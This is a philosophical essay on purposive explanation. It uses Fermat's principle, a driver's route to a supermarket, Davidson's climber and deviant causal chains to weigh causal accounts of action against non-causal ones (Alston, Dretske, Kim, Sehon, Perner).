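Someone could reply that we have assumed that the law at the surface is the real explanation. The University of Oregon's *Ray Optics via Fermat's Principle* (2024) describes Fermat's principle as geometrically equivalent to Huygens's construction. If each follows from the other, we cannot tell from their equivalence which is more basic. Perhaps light bends as it does at the surface because whole paths must have stationary times, in which case the end point belongs in the explanation.

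This reply is not very convincing for Fermat's principle itself. The wave theory explains why the principle holds, and it also applies where the principle is not enough. For example, if we cover the whole surface except for a very narrow slit, the light spreads out beyond the slit instead of following a single ray.

But physicists can also derive the laws of light waves from a principle about whole histories. In 1747 Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, a French mathematician, proposed a principle of least action, according to which nature minimises a quantity that depends on mass, distance and speed. McDonough points out that later versions of it apply to electromagnetism, quantum mechanics and relativity. The success of such principles is some reason to take them seriously as basic laws.

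Even if they are basic, an end point need not be a goal or a cause. The two ends of the path have the same role in Fermat's principle. If we exchange the lamp and the target, the quickest path is the same line in reverse. So if being mentioned in the principle made the target a goal of the light, it would make the lamp one too, which nobody believes. At most, the end point would help to explain the path without causing it, like the chess rule about bishops.

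## A drive to the supermarket: desires and beliefs as causes

When someone drains the pool, the beam of light misses its target, but a driver who finds the usual road to the supermarket closed will normally get there by another road. The obvious explanation is that she has the supermarket in mind. This is the causal account of purpose, which Buridan, Hobbes and Spinoza each held in some form. Her drive is a good test of it because we can separately change where the supermarket is, where she thinks it is and whether it will be open when she arrives.

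### What makes her turn

Suppose she turns east at a T-junction to get to the supermarket, where she will arrive ten minutes later if all goes well. On the causal account, things that already exist cause the turn. She has a representation of herself arriving at the shop and a mental map of the streets, which may be inaccurate. Her brain searches this map for a route to the shop, and her nerves signal her muscles to turn the wheel.

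The search may well run backwards from the goal. To reach the car park she must be on Mill Road, to get onto Mill Road she must pass the church, and to pass the church she must turn east at this junction. But only the order in which she thinks of the places is reversed, and she does all of this thinking before she turns the wheel.

Now suppose the town has one supermarket, either east or west of the junction, and she has a definite belief about which side it is on. There are four possible cases.

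| Where the shop is | She believes it is east | She believes it is west |
|---|---|---|
| East | Turns east and arrives | Turns west and does not arrive |
| West | Turns east and does not arrive | Turns west and arrives |

If we move the shop without changing her belief about where it is, she turns the same way as before, but if we change her belief without moving the shop, she turns the other way. Each change is an intervention, which means that we change one factor from outside and hold the others fixed to see whether the behaviour changes. Her turn depends on where she believes the shop is, rather than where it actually is. When she is wrong about the shop's location, she never arrives, so her arrival cannot explain why she turned.

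Her belief usually depends on where the shop is, because she has seen it there. So the shop's position helps to cause the turn, but only through what she saw on earlier visits.

She could also be right that the shop is east and still fail. Suppose a power cut has made the manager lock the doors at noon. She turns east, reaches the car park and goes home without any shopping. If she had heard about the power cut on the radio before the junction, she would have gone somewhere else, so the closure can affect her route only if she learns of it.

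### Why her arrival adds nothing to the prediction

Her arrival might still seem relevant to predicting the turn, because the two are correlated. Suppose 100 drivers want to get to the supermarket, which is east. Ninety believe it is east and ten believe it is west. They all turn accordingly, but nine of those who go east have a puncture and give up, so 81 arrive. If we know only that someone is one of the 100, the probability that she turned east is 90 per cent. It rises to 100 per cent if we learn that she arrived, and falls to about 47 per cent if we learn that she didn't, since only nine of the 19 who failed to arrive had turned east.

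But suppose we already know that she believed the shop was east. We can then be sure that she turned east, and it makes no difference whether we go on to learn that she arrived or that she had a puncture. Her state at the junction "screens off" the arrival from the turn:

P(turns east | present state and arrival) = P(turns east | present state)

Similarly, a falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the air pressure.

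The equation requires the driver's full present state, not just her desire and belief. Suppose three of the ninety absent-mindedly turn west because that is their way to work. If we know only that a driver wanted to reach the shop and believed it was east, we learn something about the turn from her arrival, because we can then rule out that she was one of the three. We learn nothing more about the turn from her arrival if our description of her state at the junction also includes her habits and distraction.

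If her brain worked partly by chance, her arrival would give us further evidence that she had turned east, even if we already had a complete description of her brain. This would be because turning east helps to cause the arrival, and effects are evidence of their causes, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain. It would not show that the arrival caused the turn. Someone predicting the turn as she approaches the junction can't use this evidence, because it does not exist yet.

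Her state of mind at the junction may be enough to predict the turn, but the rest of the drive also depends on what happens on the road. She may meet a barrier and go another way, or have an accident and not get there at all. Even the small movements of her hands depend on gusts of wind, which nobody could predict by examining her brain at the junction. She keeps correcting her course as she drives, and each correction responds to something that has already happened, such as a barrier she has seen or a drift to the left she has felt. So predicting the later steps requires no more knowledge of the future than predicting the first, provided that we include the state of the road at each step as well as the state of the driver.

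This explains why "she's going to the supermarket" is often the more useful prediction. We can say that she will probably be there by half past three without knowing anything about the wind, because we expect her to correct for it. But this works only if her beliefs about the route are right. If they're wrong, treating the shop as attracting the car will lead us to predict that she arrives, and we would need to know her beliefs to predict where she gets lost.

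### The reason she had and the reason she acted on

Suppose the driver has a second reason to turn east. She wants to buy milk, but she also wants to see the house her former husband has just bought on the same road. Either desire would make it sensible to turn east. But she might have turned only for the milk, in which case she did not turn in order to see the house.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this possibility central to his argument that reasons are causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). At the time, many philosophers thought that reasons could not cause anything. They denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" stated a cause, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning this consensus.

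According to Davidson, an agent's primary reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude" and a belief. A pro attitude is a desire or anything similar, such as a sense of duty or a passing urge. The driver has a pro attitude towards actions that will get her to the supermarket, and she believes that turning east is one of them. Davidson's main thesis is that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

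A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but gives no reason for alerting the prowler.

Davidson also observes that the man's desire to turn on the light is not a desire for a particular event, which bears on the objection from time. He turns it on at a precise moment and in a particular way, but any of indefinitely many ways of turning it on would have satisfied his desire. Similarly, the driver wants to get to the shop, and her desire is not for the particular arrival that will take place at 3.27 in the third parking space from the left. She could have the same desire even if she never arrived.

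The argument for the thesis is that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Both of the driver's reasons justify the turn from her point of view, so justification can't distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. Davidson thinks the difference is that she turned *because* she wanted milk, and that we understand this "because" if it means that the desire helped to cause the turn.

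A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, thought that we understand a driver's arm movement by seeing it as signalling, given that the driver is approaching a turn and knows the rules of the road. Davidson replied that all of this could be true without explaining why the driver raised his arm. For instance, the driver might know that he ought to signal but put his arm out only to wave to a friend.

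Davidson offers this as the best explanation available "failing a satisfactory alternative", not as a proof. But anyone who denies that we name a cause when we cite her goal must say what else makes it true that she went for the milk.

The argument might seem to depend on the English word "because". Fred Dretske compared a duke who stood up because the queen entered the room with a thermostat that turned the furnace on because the room became too cold. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that Dutch has different words for the two cases: of the two, *doordat* can be used only for the thermostat and *aangezien* only for the duke. This is good evidence that people distinguish acting for a reason from being made to move. But Davidson could agree, since he thinks reasons are causes that also justify. The argument can also be made in Dutch, since a driver with two reasons to turn east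 may still have acted on only one of them.

Davidson's critics also argued that a desire cannot cause anything because it is a state, not an event. He answered that people often give states as causes, as when they say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Usually an event is involved as well. The signalling driver, for example, raised his arm at the moment he noticed his turn coming up.

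Another objection was that causes fall under laws, and no strict law predicts what people with a given desire and belief will do. Davidson replies that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A causal law must cover the case, but it need not be stated in the words we use to describe it. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* might cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but we wouldn't look for a law that links such events by the pages they were reported on. Likewise, he says, the laws that connect reasons with actions may be stated in neurological, chemical or physical terms.

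### An earlier desire or a present plan

On the most common version of the causal account, "she turned in order to get to the supermarket" refers to a desire and a belief that she had before she turned. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, describes this reading as dominant among English-speaking philosophers. On this reading, "he turned the key to start the motor" means that he wanted the motor to start, believed that turning the key would start it, and turned the key as a result.

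Alston thinks this reading puts the explanation at the wrong time. He imagines going to the refrigerator for some tonic to have with gin. Just as he begins to open the door, it occurs to him that a cold beer would be better, and he keeps opening the door. From then on he is opening it to get a beer, although the desire for tonic started the movement.

On Alston's own view, such explanations describe the plan that guides the action while it happens. The plan represents a goal and the means to it, and the agent uses it to check progress and correct mistakes. He argues that how the plan arose does not matter. Someone whose plans sometimes appeared from nowhere, without any earlier desire, could still be opening the refrigerator in order to get a beer.

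Alston grants that explaining an action by its plan presupposes a cause, though he does not think the explanation cites one. If turning east were not in the driver's plan, she would not be turning east, at least not intentionally. He compares this to explaining that a computer is making a space in a document in order to insert a paragraph. That explanation describes part of the program and presupposes that something in the hardware is carrying it out, but does not specify what.

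The refrigerator example is convincing about timing. If the driver decides halfway round the corner to go to the bakery instead, which is also east, she finishes the turn in order to get to the bakery. But Davidson could accept this by allowing that the desire that explains an action may begin during the action. On both views, whatever guides the turn exists no later than the turn, and that is enough to answer the objection from time.

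### The soprano and the glass

Davidson's reply about laws creates a new difficulty. If the laws that connect the driver's belief with her movements are neurological, perhaps her movements depend only on the state of her neurons, and it makes no difference that the state is a belief about a shop. Bennett raised the same problem for Spinoza when he asked whether a thought's content could make a difference to its effects.

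Dretske illustrated the problem with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. She may be singing words of supplication, but, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him, "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect". The glass would still have broken if the sounds had meant something else, or nothing. Dretske thought that beliefs and desires would hardly be worth having if their meaning were just as irrelevant to their effects.

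So even if we show that the driver's belief causes the turn, we still need to know whether the belief's content, that the shop is east, makes a difference to the turn.

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, developed an argument that it does not. Applied to the driver, his exclusion argument runs as follows.

1. The movement of her arms has a sufficient physical cause, such as a pattern of activity in her brain.
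2. The content of her belief is not a physical property of that pattern.
3. Bodily movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a man's death would have if two gunmen shot him at the same moment.
4. So the content of her belief plays no part in causing her arms to move.

The first premise applies a general principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that one might regard this principle as a well-confirmed result of science or as one of its working assumptions. Lynne Rudder Baker concluded from the argument that we should instead reject the principle, because she thought we have better reason to trust explanations by beliefs and desires than any abstract principle that conflicts with them.

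It seems better to question the third premise. The two gunmen act independently, and either could have fired without the other. The driver's belief and her brain activity are not independent in this way, because she has the belief at least partly by having a brain in that state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* also discusses whether the argument would extend to geology, biology and economics. If it did, an earthquake could not cause a landslide, because the movements of particles would already be sufficient, and this would be a reason to suspect the argument.

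Bennett's other worry, that what a thought is about depends on its relations to other things, does not need Kim's premises. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* describes the standard example, in which your thoughts are about water because you live in a world that has water, while a physically identical twin elsewhere has thoughts about a different liquid. Similarly, two drivers with identical brains might reach identical junctions in different towns. Each thinks of her own town's supermarket, so their beliefs have different contents, but their arms move in the same way. It looks as if their brains alone cause these movements, whatever the content of their beliefs.

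### How a belief might come to control the wheel

Dretske answered the worry about content by arguing that reasons and neurons explain different things. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets off an effect, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor to move. The hardware and the program are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, for example, printing a page.

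Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, sets out how the account applies to beliefs. An internal state indicates a fact if, in the right conditions, the state occurs only when that fact holds. Suppose that while the driver was learning her way around, one state of her brain occurred only when the road to the east led to the shop. Turning east in that state got her what she wanted. Because the state indicated this fact, the learning process gave it control over the eastward turn. The state thereby acquired the function of indicating where the shop is, and it could then misrepresent the shop's location, as it would if the shop moved.

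On this account, a neuroscientist who traces the signals from a driver's brain to her arms finds what triggered the movement. The driver's belief explains why that brain state produces an eastward turn and not some other movement, so the two explanations don't compete. The account also doesn't rely on future events, because the learning took place in the past.

One of Ludwig's objections is that when we ask why someone did something, we are not usually asking about her education. If we became convinced that a person had come into existence only five minutes ago, we would still explain what he did by his reasons. Alston makes a similar point with his plans from nowhere.

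Ludwig also points out that no belief is tied to a single kind of behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. The driver's belief that the shop is east makes her turn east when she wants milk, but it would make her turn west if she wanted to avoid a cashier who works there. If learning connected the belief only with turning east, Dretske has not explained how the same belief could make her turn west.

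The most damaging objection is that, on Dretske's account, the state acquires its content by coming to control the movement, so the content can't explain why the state came to control it. The state came to control the movement because it already indicated where the shop was. Indicating is not yet representing, since an indicator can't be wrong. Dretske might say that we mention the content as a way of pointing to this earlier fact. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we would mention the content at all if the earlier fact is what explains the control.

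Even if Dretske could answer this, many critics thought he had explained the wrong thing. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports their complaint that he explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know how content matters on each occasion. We wanted to know why the driver turned east this afternoon, and Dretske explains that less convincingly than he explains how brain states come to represent things.

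### Changing what she believes

The table at the junction suggests a simpler answer. On the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward developed most fully, one thing is a cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second. So the driver's belief is a cause of her turn if some intervention on what she believes would change which way she turns.

If a passenger tells her just before the junction that the shop has moved, and she believes him, she will turn west. *How Can Content Have Causal Role?* has an example in which the desire changes instead of the belief. Someone who wants his friend Jim to drink a beer, and believes there is one in the fridge, goes to the fridge. If he had wanted Jim to eat gelato, he would have driven downtown.

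The soprano's words fail this test, because the glass will break whether she sings a prayer or a recipe at the same pitch and volume. The driver, by contrast, will turn west if her passenger convinces her that the shop is west, whether he speaks, points at a new sign or shows her a message in any language she reads. These signals have little in common physically, and they presumably affect her brain by different routes. A sound as loud as his voice that meant nothing to her would not change her route.

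A defender of Kim could reply that the passenger has also changed the driver's brain. To be sure that the belief's content made the difference, we would have to change the content while keeping her brain the same. This is usually impossible, because a brain in exactly the same state will have the same beliefs, except in cases like that of the two towns.

But this demand is too strict. We say that warming a room makes a metal strip in the thermostat bend, although nobody could warm the air without changing the motion of its molecules. An intervention has to hold fixed the other things that might independently affect the outcome, such as whether the road is open, but not what makes it true that the room is warm or that she believes what she does.

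The case of the two towns is also less troubling on this view. Which town's supermarket a driver is thinking of doesn't affect how her arms move. But both drivers believe that the shop is to the east, and if we changed that belief in either of them, she would turn the other way. The explanation of the turn relies on that part of the content.

Whether this fully answers Kim depends on what a cause has to do. If a cause must pass something on to its effect, as a moving ball passes on motion, then neurons and muscles may be the only causes of the turn. But her belief about where the supermarket is also counts as a cause if a cause is something whose variation would make a difference to the effect. Vaassen (2023), in *Mental Causation for Standard Dualists*, argues that current theories of causation give mental states a good chance of being causes even if they are not physical. The difference-making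 account seems to be the relevant one for explaining her behaviour, because we want to know why she went east rather than west. She did so because she wanted to get to the supermarket and thought it was east.

### Describing a desire without mentioning the future

Someone sympathetic to Aristotle could object that this explanation still refers to the goal implicitly, through the words "desire" and "plan", since people desire and plan things that have not happened yet. We have to mention the driver's being at the supermarket to say which desire she has, to say that she has taken a wrong turning, or to explain why she then turns round.

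A causal account can accept all of this. It claims that the cause of the turn exists before or during the turn, not that we can describe the cause without mentioning anything later. Davidson's discussion of solubility helps to show the difference. We define solubility by what happens when we put something in water. A sugar lump still in its packet is soluble, even if someone throws the packet away, and nobody infers that dissolving later makes it soluble now. Similarly, we can describe the driver's desire by the arrival that would satisfy it, although the desire, not the arrival, moves her. Davidson adds that desires are less closely tied to actions than solubility is to dissolving, because desires also appear in feelings and other behaviour.

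The complaint would be more serious if a plan had to contain the idea of doing one thing in order to do another, because we would then be explaining "in order to" in terms of itself. Alston tried to distinguish means from ends in a plan without using the phrase. On his account, a means is in the plan only because the agent believes that it will lead to the end, and it drops out when it is no longer useful. If the refrigerator door swings open by itself, the agent stops trying to pull it. If the driver finds that a diversion has already brought her to Mill Road, she no longer plans to turn at the church, but she still plans to go to the supermarket.

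A causal theorist must still explain what makes a state of her brain about the supermarket. Saying that the state's job is to get her there would explain her purpose by the purpose of something in her head. Dretske hoped to avoid this circularity by appealing only to what had happened while she was learning. If his account fails, the causal theorist needs another one. But the explanation can't be that she will reach the supermarket, because she represents it just as well on the day when she has the map wrong and ends up at the reservoir.

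## A climber who loses his grip: when a desire causes a movement that has no purpose

Davidson, who argued that reasons are causes, also gave the best-known example of a desire that causes a movement without giving it a purpose. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens, and the other man falls. Davidson wrote in 1973 that the climber might never have chosen to loosen his hold, "nor did he do it intentionally" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*).

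The climber resembles the driver on her way to the supermarket in most respects. He had a desire and a belief before his hand moved, they caused it to move, and the movement brought about what he wanted. But the driver turned east in order to get to the supermarket, whereas the climber did not loosen his hold in order to be rid of the weight. So a present goal representation can cause a movement that achieves the goal but has no purpose.

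This doesn't help anyone who thinks that outcomes cause behaviour, since the man fell after the hand had loosened. The movement must lack a purpose because of how the desire led to it. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and causal theorists usually say that a desire must cause an action "in the right way". It is difficult to explain what the right way is without saying that it is the way desires cause actions that have a purpose.

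In Davidson's second example, a man tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man's shot led to the death he wanted, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally. The causal chain goes astray after he pulls the trigger, rather than before the bodily movement, as it does with the climber.

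### Matching the plan

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed in 1994 that people act intentionally only if they follow a plan that is part of their intention. Suppose a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the man to death. On their account, the gunman did not kill him intentionally, because he had planned to kill him with the bullet.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this changes the example, because the gunman may have intended only to shoot his victim dead, without settling how. A more elaborate accident could also satisfy a more detailed plan. Suppose he planned to hit her in the chest. The bullet does hit her chest, but a bullet-proof vest stops it, and the impact throws her onto a knife, which kills her. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill her, but Di Nucci thinks we would have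 to keep adding details until the plan was more specific than people's plans really are.

In Di Nucci's hardest case, events match even a very specific plan. Ian shoots at Jen, meaning to put a bullet through her forehead. The bullet hits her there only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and steers it. Di Nucci thinks that the superhero killed Jen and that Ian did not.

The climber is a problem for this proposal too. If he had a plan, it was to open his hand, and his hand opened. Mele and Moser require the plan to guide the agent "suitably", so they could answer that the climber's plan did not guide him. That excludes the climber, but "suitably" then needs as much explanation as "in the right way".

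### Nerves and content

Mele has also suggested that an intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing like the climber's nervousness in between. But something always comes between an intention and a movement, if only signals in the nerves, so we still need to know why nervousness is the wrong sort of intermediate cause. Mele imagined agents whose brains block any command to the muscles that nervousness produces, so that an intention could never make their hands slip. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, replies that this excludes too much, because some people do their best in a competition or an exam only when wanting to do well has made them nervous, and a sprinter whose nerves get her off the blocks faster is still running in order to win.

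Markus Schlosser proposed that, in an action, the intention must cause the movement because of what the intention is about. He thought the climber's intention did not, because it worked through nervousness, which isn't about anything. Torbjörn Tännsjö answered that ordinary actions also include movements of this kind. When someone kicks a ball, the wish to kick it causes many small leg movements that the wish does not represent. Di Nucci thinks Schlosser could accept this and say that the kick is intentional but these small movements are not.

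Di Nucci holds that an effect produced through nervousness can depend on the content of a desire. He seems to be right. The thought unnerved the climber because it was about dropping a man, and if he had wanted lunch instead, he would have kept his grip. So the content of his desire made a difference to the movement, by the same test that showed the driver's belief about the shop made a difference to her turn.

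This suggests that the test was too coarse to identify a purpose. The driver turned whichever way made sense given her belief, but the climber's movements did not follow his desires in this way. If he had wanted to drop the man ten minutes later, or with his other hand, the thought might have unnerved him just as much and made the same hand slip at the same moment.

### Sensitivity and guidance

Several causal theorists, including Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, therefore require an action to be sensitive to what the agent needs to do and to the information he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the climber. He would have let go in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. A climber who was trying to drop the man would have shaken off the sticky rope or undone the latch.

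Ian's case is harder. Suppose that the superhero would have followed any plan Ian had, so that the bullet would have hit Jen's shoulder if Ian had planned that. Jen's death then depends in detail on Ian's plan, yet Di Nucci says that Ian did not kill her. If a steering device in the bullet had done the superhero's job without Ian's knowledge, most people would probably say that Ian killed Jen intentionally. The superhero may seem different only because he could have decided to let the bullet miss. That matters to who killed Jen, but Ian fired in order to kill her in either case. The climber is therefore the better test of what gives a movement a purpose, and sensitivity gives the right answer about him.

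Harry Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, and that it was a mistake to look for the difference between actions and mere movements in what happens beforehand. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car if he is ready and able to intervene. The climber was not guiding his hand, because he could not have closed his fingers if he had changed his mind as they began to slip.

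The implications of guidance for Ian are less clear. Di Nucci says that Ian killed Jen only if he controlled the events that caused her death, including the bullet. But people shoot each other intentionally even though nobody can guide an ordinary bullet after firing it. Di Nucci presumably means that a gunman controls the bullet by aiming. If so, we have to ask again how the bullet's path must depend on the aim.

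Di Nucci also hopes to explain action by guidance, without requiring that an intention or desire with a particular content cause the action. It is hard to see how this could explain purposes. The coasting driver would brake if the car were heading for a ditch, but not if it were heading for his house, so his readiness to intervene depends on where he wants to go. Kieran Setiya's version is more plausible. He says the agent's desire must cause the behaviour and keep guiding it towards what the agent wants.

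Joshua Shepherd's more recent *Non-deviant Causation* considers how someone with a given plan would behave across a range of circumstances. On this proposal, causation is non-deviant when it produces behaviour that is normal for that agent across the range, and produces it in the normal way. The climber's slip looks like a fluke by this standard. But the verdict on Ian depends on which circumstances we include, because the bullet always hits Jen if the superhero is always there and usually misses if he is not.

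Löhrer doubts that any such proposal can succeed in purely causal terms, because "right" is a normative word. Causes either operate or they don't, and we call a chain deviant only because it departs from what someone intended or expected. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, warns that the causal account would be circular if we could tell that a chain was deviant only by first checking whether it had produced an intentional action.

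The sensitivity condition avoids this circle because we could find out whether the climber would have shaken off a sticky rope without first deciding whether he let go on purpose. The condition is vague about how much sensitivity an action needs. A diver, for example, can do little to change her course after leaving the board. But many useful distinctions are vague, and this one clearly separates the climber from the driver.

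### Explaining an action by its end without naming a cause

Some philosophers think that causal theorists have this trouble because they assume that when we say what someone is trying to achieve, we are describing how the brain moves the body. Defenders of non-causal accounts of purpose reject this assumption, but they can still accept that brains move bodies.

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that goal-directed behaviour happens because the goal requires it. When the driver reaches the junction, it is already true that she must turn east to get to the shop. This requirement, rather than her later arrival, explains why she turns, so no future event has to cause her behaviour. If she is wrong about where the shop is, her turn is explained by what her goal requires in the situation as she sees it. But the climber's goal also required him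 to loosen his hold, and he knew it. Taylor would have to deny that his hand loosened *because* the goal required it, and this "because" needs explaining as much as "in the right way" does.

Arthur Collins removes the agent's desire from the explanation of action altogether, in a 1984 article that *Explaining Actions* (Grigore 2022) discusses in detail. He holds that we explain an action by citing its outcome as its purpose, not as its cause. He compares action to a body keeping its temperature steady. A helmsman turns the wheel one way and then the other as the wind and currents change, and the boat stays on course. We understand these movements by seeing that they all preserve the same heading.

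Collins extended this to simple actions such as switching on a light. An outcome explains an action only if the agent was disposed to overcome at least some obstacles to that outcome. If the first switch had failed, for example, she would have tried another. This condition correctly excludes the climber, who would have done nothing more if the rope had caught on his glove. It also explains how someone can act for an end that never comes about, because she has the disposition whether or not she succeeds. But the explanation then depends largely on a present state of the agent, and a causal theorist could say that this state is the desire Collins wanted to leave out.

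Grigore asks how Collins can distinguish compensation from coincidence. A broken gauge that shows the same figure whatever it measures also produces a constant result in changing conditions. In the case of body temperature, we rule out coincidence by assuming that the cold causes the shivering. Collins was unwilling to assume that the wind causes the helmsman's movements, so he relied on the claim that the helmsman would not have moved as he did if the wind had not shifted. This rules out cases like the gauge but, as Grigore says, does not explain what connects the wind with the helmsman's response.

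George Wilson, in *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1980), held that someone who acts for an end directs her behaviour at it, and that this directing does not consist in a desire causing her movements. "She left early to catch the train" describes what she was directing her behaviour at. People can aim at things that never happen, so the explanation can be true even if the train never runs. The climber was not directing his hand at anything when it slipped.

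G. F. Schueler, in *Reasons and Purposes* (2003), distinguished purposes from functions. We could study how a body's parts work and discover that it regulates its temperature. But as Grigore puts the contrast, we could not discover from the structure of a hand that it was moving to turn on a light. For Schueler, we explain the movement by the person's purpose, which we understand through her reasoning about what to do. This purpose need not be an earlier or later event that produced the movement.

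Scott Sehon has developed the non-causal view furthest. He holds that beliefs and desires are real but, according to Metapsychology's *Teleological Realism*, do not cause behaviour. On his view, we identify someone's goal by asking which goal makes the best sense of her behaviour. The behaviour should be a good way of achieving the goal, given her beliefs and circumstances, and the goal should be worth having from her point of view.

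Löhrer illustrates this with Sally, who presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key is an excellent way to delete the file, but a desire to delete it would not fit the rest of her behaviour. If she thought the key would save the file, we can understand what she did as a mistake.

A goal must also fit what the person would have done in other circumstances. Löhrer's example is a man who went to a café to meet his friends. He would have gone to the cinema if that had been the way to meet them, and he would have stayed away from the café without this goal. None of this requires the meeting to take place, so Sehon's account does not need backward causation either.

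But the man's goal may still be a cause. On the interventionist account, having the goal was a cause of his going to the café if he would have gone somewhere else had he been given a different goal. Sehon could reply that the goal is not separate from the behaviour, so we could not change the goal and let the behaviour follow. That seems wrong about someone who decides at breakfast to meet his friends at noon, since he has the goal for several hours before he sets out.

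Stout makes a different objection. When we ask why someone's body moved, we often want to know what made it move, and "to catch the train" can be a satisfactory answer. He concludes that explaining an action by its end is a kind of causal explanation. Unlike Davidson, he thinks the most basic explanations of this kind cite facts about the world, not the agent's mental states.

### Mele's challenge

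Mele presses Davidson's challenge to non-causal theorists to explain what makes it true that someone with two reasons acted on only one of them. In Mele's example, Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning but acts on only one. The time suits his schedule, and he wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at dawn.

Sehon appeals to what Al would have done in different circumstances. If Al would still have mowed with his neighbour away on holiday, he was probably not doing it for revenge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of Sehon's book of that name, argues that such evidence is not enough to establish why someone acted. In its example, Joe turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Even if he would have turned it up with his wife out shopping, he may still have done it today to annoy her. Scaring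 the cat could be a backup reason, one that would have moved him only if she had not been there.

Sehon answers that what Joe would have done depends on what he was aiming at, and that we cannot explain this aiming in other terms because it is a basic fact. Löhrer thinks that neither side then has an advantage. Causal theorists cannot observe the path from Joe's brain states to his hand, so in practice they use the same evidence as Sehon to find out why he did it. Löhrer is right about the evidence. But the causal theorist can say what sort of fact it is evidence for, and someone who knew enough about brains might be able to check that fact, whereas Sehon can only say that Joe was aiming to annoy his wife.

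Mele's other challenge concerns Norm, who intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him and send electrical jolts to his muscles, so that his body climbs exactly as he intended. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they give him back control. His behaviour fits his goals perfectly, so Sehon's account seems to imply that he is climbing the ladder. Mele thinks Norm isn't doing anything, because the Martians are moving him.

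Sehon replies that Norm is acting. He argues that if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger in this way, we would hold him responsible. The reviewer objects that we would hold him responsible only if we already thought he had acted. Sehon also describes Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors install one device that detects when she is about to move the finger and another that moves it exactly as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements as her own actions. The reviewer imagines the same equipment moving a woman's whole body and thinks the computer, not the woman, would be raising her hand.

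Sehon seems to be right about Jane, since people who use artificial limbs do things with them. Norm's case is harder to judge because the Martians, like the superhero who steers Ian's bullet, could refuse to cooperate.

In a variation, the Martians make Norm climb before he has thought of doing so. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting here, because Norm would be amazed at what his body was doing, and the goal of climbing would not make sense of his amazement. The reviewer answers that people sometimes surprise themselves, since someone deep in thought may find himself by the stove because he smelled fresh cookies.

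The reviewer then adds that Norm already wants to climb the ladder but also wants to clean the garage, and has not decided which to do. When the Martians march him up the ladder, his behaviour fits one of his desires. The reviewer thinks that Sehon must now count the climb as an action, and asks how merely adding a desire could make this difference. Sehon could say that Norm would still be amazed, since he had not decided to climb. But then it would matter whether a decision came before the movement, which is easier to explain if decisions are causes.

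The original case is also a problem for causal theorists. Norm's intention causes his movements through the Martians. The movements match his plan and follow his intention in detail, and the Martians would give up control of them if he changed his mind. A causal theorist who agrees with Mele that Norm is not acting must therefore add a condition, perhaps that no other agent may take over the movement.

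### Explaining actions by facts in their favour

The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosophers Johannes Roessler and Frank Esken make a related claim. They think that in everyday life we mostly explain actions by citing facts that count in favour of them, and mention mental states only in unusual cases. For example, we can explain why Bernhard the baker gets up at three without mentioning his beliefs or desires, by saying that the bread has to be ready by seven and he can't bake it in time otherwise.

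Part of the evidence comes from a standard experiment in which young children watch someone put an object in one box and leave the room. Another person then moves the object to a second box. Three-year-olds consistently say that the first person will look in the second box when she returns. Children usually give the right answer, the first box, only from about the age of four. Perner and his colleagues suggest that three-year-olds predict what the first person has good reason to do, given where the object really is.

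Adults know that people act on false beliefs. If a driver heading for a shop turns east when the shop is west, no fact gives her a good reason to turn that way. Perner and his colleagues say that we consider what would be a good reason from her perspective, and that we can do this without thinking about beliefs as mental states. We might think, for example, that if the shop were east, she would have good reason to turn east. But to know which imaginary situation to consider, we need to know where she thinks the shop is.

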